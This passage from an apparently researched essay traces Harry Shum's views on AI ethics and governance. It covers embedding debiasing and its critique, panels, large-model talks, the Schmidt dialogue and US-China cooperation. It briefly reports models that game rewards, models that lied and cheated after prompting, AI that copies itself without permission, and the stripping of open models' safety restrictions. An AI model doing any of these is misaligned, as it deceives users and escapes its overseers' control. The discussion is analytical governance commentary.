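The embedding in the paper has 300 numbers per word, but three are enough for an example. Let g = (1, 0, 0), programmer = (−0.6, 0.64, 0.48), woman = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and man = (−0.6, 0.8, 0). The projection of "programmer" on g is −0.6. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.64, 0.48), which has length 0.8. Dividing by that length gives the neutralised vector, (0, 0.8, 0.6).

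The average of "woman" and "man" is (0.1, 0.7, 0), so ν = (0, 0.7, 0) and √(1 − 0.49) is about 0.714. The new vectors are (0.714, 0.7, 0) for "woman" and (−0.714, 0.7, 0) for "man". Multiplying and adding as before gives the similarity of "programmer" to each word:

| Stage | Similarity to "woman" | Similarity to "man" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | −0.10 | 0.87 |
| After neutralising | 0.48 | 0.64 |
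| After equalising | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Neutralising removes most of the gap in this example. The rest remains because "woman" and "man" also differ in ways unrelated to g, and equalising corrects for those differences.

To test the method, the researchers had a program generate 150 analogies for "she" and "he", and ten American crowd workers judged each one. The share of analogies that at least half of the workers considered stereotyped fell from 19% before the treatment to 6% after it. For "he is to doctor as she is to", the answer changed from "nurse" to "physician". The embedding did about as well as before on standard tests of word similarity and analogies.

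But the researchers were mainly testing what they had changed. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked at how the supposedly neutral words relate to each other. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding and had a program sort them into two clusters using only their vectors. The clusters matched the words' original gender bias with 99.9% accuracy before the treatment and 92.5% after it.

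They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and asked it to predict the original bias of 4,000 others. Treatment lowered its accuracy only from 98.25% to 88.88%. After treatment, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens CVs could therefore still use words that are neutral by the official measure to learn to prefer male applicants.

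Bolukbasi and colleagues had a measure of this kind of indirect bias and showed an improvement on one example, the association of "receptionist" with softball rather than football, but they had no reliable way to test it across the whole embedding. Gonen and Goldberg's result is strong evidence that the method hides much of the bias it is supposed to remove. In 2022, almost three years later, Shum still listed debiasing word embeddings as an example of good practice, and the abstract does not mention the criticism.

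The method also does not carry over directly to large language models, because it edits a fixed list of word vectors, while these models compute each word's representation from its context.

### The 2020 panel on emerging technologies

Between the two lectures, Shum moderated a panel on ethics at the second World Forum on Science and Technology for Development, in 2020. The journal 科技导报 printed the discussion as *认识及应对新兴技术带来的伦理问题* (2021). The printed version has no opening speech by Shum, so the only evidence of his views there is in the short remarks around his questions.

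He began by asking what ethical problems emerging technologies cause, and what risks follow. He then asked how views of these problems differ between countries with different cultures and levels of development, giving the example that robots made in East Asia tend to be cute while Western ones seem more "violent". Gong Ke, president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, was more struck by the similarities. His federation had compared the principles of many universities and countries and found them very similar, though he thought countries at different stages of development had different priorities, such as protecting data or sharing it.

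Shum next asked how to strengthen international cooperation on the ethics of technology and how to build a global system of governance. He called governance a shared human responsibility and cooperation a "required course" for all countries, whatever their differences. He also wanted faster development of authoritative think tanks and wider awareness of ethics.

The best support for Shum's view that principles are not enough came from Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua. Xue had surveyed scientists who publish on gene editing, a field with more than 60 ethical declarations. About 40% of those who replied had never heard of the declarations, and only 20% had really studied them. The figures are rough because the response rate was low, but scientists who ignored the survey probably don't know the declarations any better. Gong concluded, much as Shum did, that upholding principles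 takes technical means, standards and testing methods.

Shum then asked how the scientific community should meet its responsibilities and involve the public, and how technology companies understand the governance of ethics. Horvitz answered the last question by describing Aether's working groups and saying that senior management needed to take part. In the printed text, Shum did not then ask what the committee had stopped or changed.

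He closed with Kant's principle that people are ends, not tools. He said technology should reflect human values rather than be an end in itself.

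## Large models and international governance, 2023 to 2026

Since ChatGPT made large language models widely known in late 2022, Shum has spoken about them mainly as a technologist and the head of a research institute. He says little about governance in these talks. The subject comes up more in his public conversations at WAIC, but he usually asks the questions there, so most of the published opinions are his guests'.

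### Computing power, data and a little governance

Shum offered "eight thoughts" on large models at the Bund Summit, a finance conference in Shanghai, in September 2024. The first was that developing them requires a minimum level of computing power. *Eight Thoughts on the Age of Large Models* (Adminso, 2024), a summary of the talk, lists the other main subjects in its full title as data, applications and the future.

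Around the end of that year he gave a longer version with ten thoughts. The eighth was to take AI governance seriously, and the ninth was to rethink the relationship between people and machines. He argued that governance matters because AI's effects on industry and society are so large that everyone has to face them together, but this argument doesn't specify who should do what.

Shum's talk at the IDEA conference in November 2024 was about computing power, algorithms and data, according to the trade newspaper China Electronics News (2024). He expected the computing power needed for training to grow with the square of a model's size. This follows if developers increase the training data in proportion to the model's size, because a model twice as large, trained on twice as much text, needs about four times as much computation.

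The newspaper put GPT-4's training data at about 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which is nearly all the cleaned internet text available. Shum concluded that developers would have to produce synthetic data, especially text with strong logical structure. For synthetic text, the datasheets he recommended in 2020 would also need to identify the model that generated it, because that model's biases can pass into models trained on the text.

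Shum predicted that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, would bring striking breakthroughs. His prediction proved correct two months later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose reasoning ability came largely from this method. Models trained this way sometimes find ways to earn the reward without doing the task, which is a known safety problem.

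The programme for the 2025 conference, IDEA研究院's *2025 IDEA大会 会议手册* (2025), schedules Shum's keynote and the institute's product announcements together in a two-hour session on 22 November. It lists the conference's three themes as observing new technology, putting innovations into practice, and business. Governance is not among them, which is unsurprising for an institute whose purpose is to develop technology and bring it to market. The programme can't show, however, what Shum said on the day.

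### Interviewing at WAIC

Shum's WAIC conversations began before the boom in large models. Yicai's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation in the Age of AI* (2023) lists the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and his adviser Joshua Cooper Ramo as guests in 2021, and the mathematician Shing-Tung Yau in 2022. Kissinger, then 98, told Shum he was deeply concerned about AI. He wanted human destiny and dignity to stay at the centre of its development and called for a balance between excitement and vigilance.

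In July 2023 Shum's guest was Saifur Rahman, president of IEEE, an engineering association with more than 400,000 members. They discussed how such a body could promote scientific cooperation and train people.

A professional body such as IEEE may have little control over this. In May 2019, for example, US export controls led IEEE to stop employees of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after the US Commerce Department clarified the rules.

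### The dialogue with Eric Schmidt

Shum interviewed Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, at the opening ceremony of WAIC on 26 July 2025. That morning China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based tentatively in Shanghai, and the conference had released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs (2025). President Xi Jinping promoted the proposal at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that November, and he gave the opening speech at WAIC in July 2026.

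The organiser's press release (WAIC, 2025) is the best guide to who said what. Shum first asked Schmidt about the state of AI in China. Geopolitechs reported that Schmidt called the country's progress over the previous two years remarkable. Schmidt also said that the most pressing problem in global governance was the lack of agreement on "who defines the boundaries of use", rather than access to models.

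WAIC attributes this last idea to Schmidt alone, and 李 (2025), in *【2025WAIC】施密特与沈向洋议AI*, describes Shum as the host. 李 and Fan (2025), in *Cooperation on AI hailed at WAIC*, both attribute a similar statement to "the conversation", which could be read as crediting Shum too.

The conversation moved on to cooperation between China and the United States, which Schmidt said had to rest on shared goals. He cited Kissinger's view that two sides with a common goal can reach an agreement, and pointed out that the two countries had built diplomatic relations from nothing. He also recalled that Google, Microsoft and Apple had competed fiercely while he ran Google, and said this had moved the whole industry forward. He thought competition between countries could have a similar effect.

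Schmidt said governments had to discuss AI that controls weapons, copies itself or learns on its own. Reports differ on what he wanted them to do. In Fan's version, governments should meet to clarify whether AI may do these things at all, which is a sensible agenda. In the version from Geopolitechs, when an AI system starts doing them without permission, the response should be dialogue rather than a simple shutdown. That would be dangerous advice if he meant it literally, because a system that is copying itself may spread a long way before two governments have arranged to talk. WAIC reports a third position, that he opposed simply halting development, and this is probably the closest to what he meant.

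In his other recorded question, Shum asked Schmidt, as someone with long experience of open innovation, how to balance openness with the spread of the technology. Under Schmidt, Google had released its Android phone software as open source.

Schmidt replied that most leading Chinese models were open, so anyone could download and change them, while most leading American ones were not. Openness lets more people contribute, but it also lets users remove a model's safety restrictions. A company can control a closed model more easily. Schmidt wanted to preserve openness and have countries work together on better protections.

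Schmidt acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to make AI follow rules reliably. He mentioned an American study in which models still lied and cheated after slight prompting. Ideally, he said, a model would never learn how to do bad things during training. This confuses keeping a model ignorant of wrongdoing with making it unwilling to do wrong. A model needs to understand fraud to help a bank detect it, and a model with good values can have that knowledge and still refuse to commit fraud. According to WAIC's summary, Schmidt also recommended training that instils human values.

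The only record of Shum's own opinion is a sentence in the Shanghai government's *How can China and the US shape the future of AI together* (2025), which reports that he "emphasized the importance of continued dialogue to foster mutual understanding". It gives no reasons and does not specify who should talk or about what. Schmidt wanted China and the US to reach agreement on particular dangers, while Shum, as reported, asked only for continued talks and better understanding. Shum's questions as interviewer are little evidence of his views, because he could ask about open models or cooperation without holding a view on either.

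### What China and the United States could agree on

The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made a more detailed case for cooperation in his speech at WAIC that day. He thought countries would struggle to cooperate on cyberattacks, lethal weapons or misinformation because their interests differ. But no government wants AI to take control from people, so he thought a country that found a way to prevent this would probably share it, even with a rival. He proposed an international network of AI safety agencies, in which each country would do its own research and share the results.

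Hinton's plan depends on his belief that making AI intelligent and making it benevolent are separate problems, so that countries could share their methods for making AI benevolent without revealing how they make it intelligent. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, questioned this in a public conversation with him. Zhou suggested that methods that keep today's models benevolent might fail on more intelligent ones, just as Newton's laws work at low speeds but fail near the speed of light.

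Hinton agreed that the methods would probably have to change as systems became more capable. This weakens his plan, because if a safety method works only on the most advanced models, sharing it could reveal how those models work, and a government might then prefer to keep it secret.

Wang Dong and Zhang Xueyu (2025), of Peking University, made a more political argument in *全球人工智能治理的中国愿景*. They presented China's approach as favoring consultation over technological confrontation, and common security over one country's monopoly. They thought this approach was workable when governance was divided and trust was low, though the lack of trust is also the main reason to doubt that such talks will succeed.

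A July 2026 report from Fudan University in Shanghai found that competition over chips, computing power, models, minerals, data and technical standards was already fragmenting AI governance. According to the report, competition does speed up the technology, as Schmidt said, but export controls and technology alliances can raise the cost of working across borders and leave smaller countries with fewer choices. Schmidt's comparison with Google and Apple also leaves out the courts, which can enforce the laws companies compete under but cannot do the same to China or the United States.

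The White House published its AI plan in the same week as China's, and the two governments disagreed on where rules should come from. According to a comparison by Geopolitechs, the American plan emphasised US leadership in setting global standards, while China's named the United Nations as the main channel.

An agreement would also need a way to check that each side was keeping to it. Trained models are harder to count than missiles because they are files that people can copy and hide. Shum's point about computing power helps a little, since training the largest models takes enormous data centres, which are hard to conceal. But a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its computers are doing, and running a finished model takes far less equipment than training it.

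Scientists from China and the West tried to address this just before WAIC, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai. They called for "red lines" that countries could verify, and for an international body to bring national safety agencies together and promote standard tests. They also wanted developers to test advanced models internally and through third parties before deployment, and to tell governments if a model reached a dangerous threshold, such as the ability to help non-experts make biochemical weapons. These proposals are much more specific than anything Shum has reportedly said about international governance, but they don't specify how one country would inspect another's laboratories.

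Talks can also go on for years without producing binding commitments. China's Action Plan has 13 sections, including one on safety that covers risk assessment, testing, sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies. Its verbs are mostly "encourage", "support", "promote" and "explore". It sets no deadlines or penalties, so a government could endorse the whole plan without changing anything it does.

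Official talks between China and the United States have had mixed results. The two governments held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Six months later, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a real achievement, but it was narrow and included no way to check compliance.

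Dialogue still seems worth having, mainly because some kinds of cooperation need less trust than others. A country can test a rival's safety method on its own models, but it has no such way to check a rival's promise not to train a dangerous model. Shared research and warnings about incidents are therefore more realistic early goals than binding limits. They are also closer to what Shum has in mind, if "mutual understanding" is a fair summary of his position.

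### The Beijing lab's papers with a military university

Research cooperation also carries risks. On 10 April 2019, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft Research Asia, Shum's old lab in Beijing, had published three papers in 2018 with researchers affiliated with China's National University of Defense Technology. The university answers to the Central Military Commission, which commands the Chinese armed forces.

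One of the papers described a way of reconstructing a person's surroundings from an image of their face. Experts told the newspaper that the method could be useful for surveillance and censorship. Senator Marco Rubio accused American companies of helping the Chinese government's censorship system.

Such methods also have harmless uses. The highlights on a face reveal where the light is coming from, which lets software add a virtual object to a photograph with matching light. Publication also meant that anyone, including the Chinese military, could read the results without having helped to write them. But collaborators also learn techniques, get advice and make contacts, so publication doesn't fully answer the criticism.

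Microsoft replied that its researchers did fundamental research with leading scholars around the world, followed US and local law, and published the results so everyone could benefit. Nadella defended the general approach in a BBC interview that October, arguing that barriers to open research might do more harm than good.

Shum still led Microsoft's AI and Research group, which included the lab, when the story appeared. The ethics review he had promised about two weeks earlier was for products, so it would probably not have covered the papers. Microsoft replied in a statement, and Shum is not known to have answered the criticism publicly.

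### Public statements on extreme risk

Shum has not been prominent in the public campaigns about extreme AI risk, although some of his former colleagues have. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Horvitz signed it, as did Ya-Qin Zhang, who had run the Beijing lab before Shum.

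Geopolitechs names Hinton, Zhou, Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, as participants in the discussions that led to the 2025 Shanghai statement. It does not name Shum, but it mentions only a few well-known scientists, so he may still have signed. Even if he did not sign, that would not mean he disagreed.
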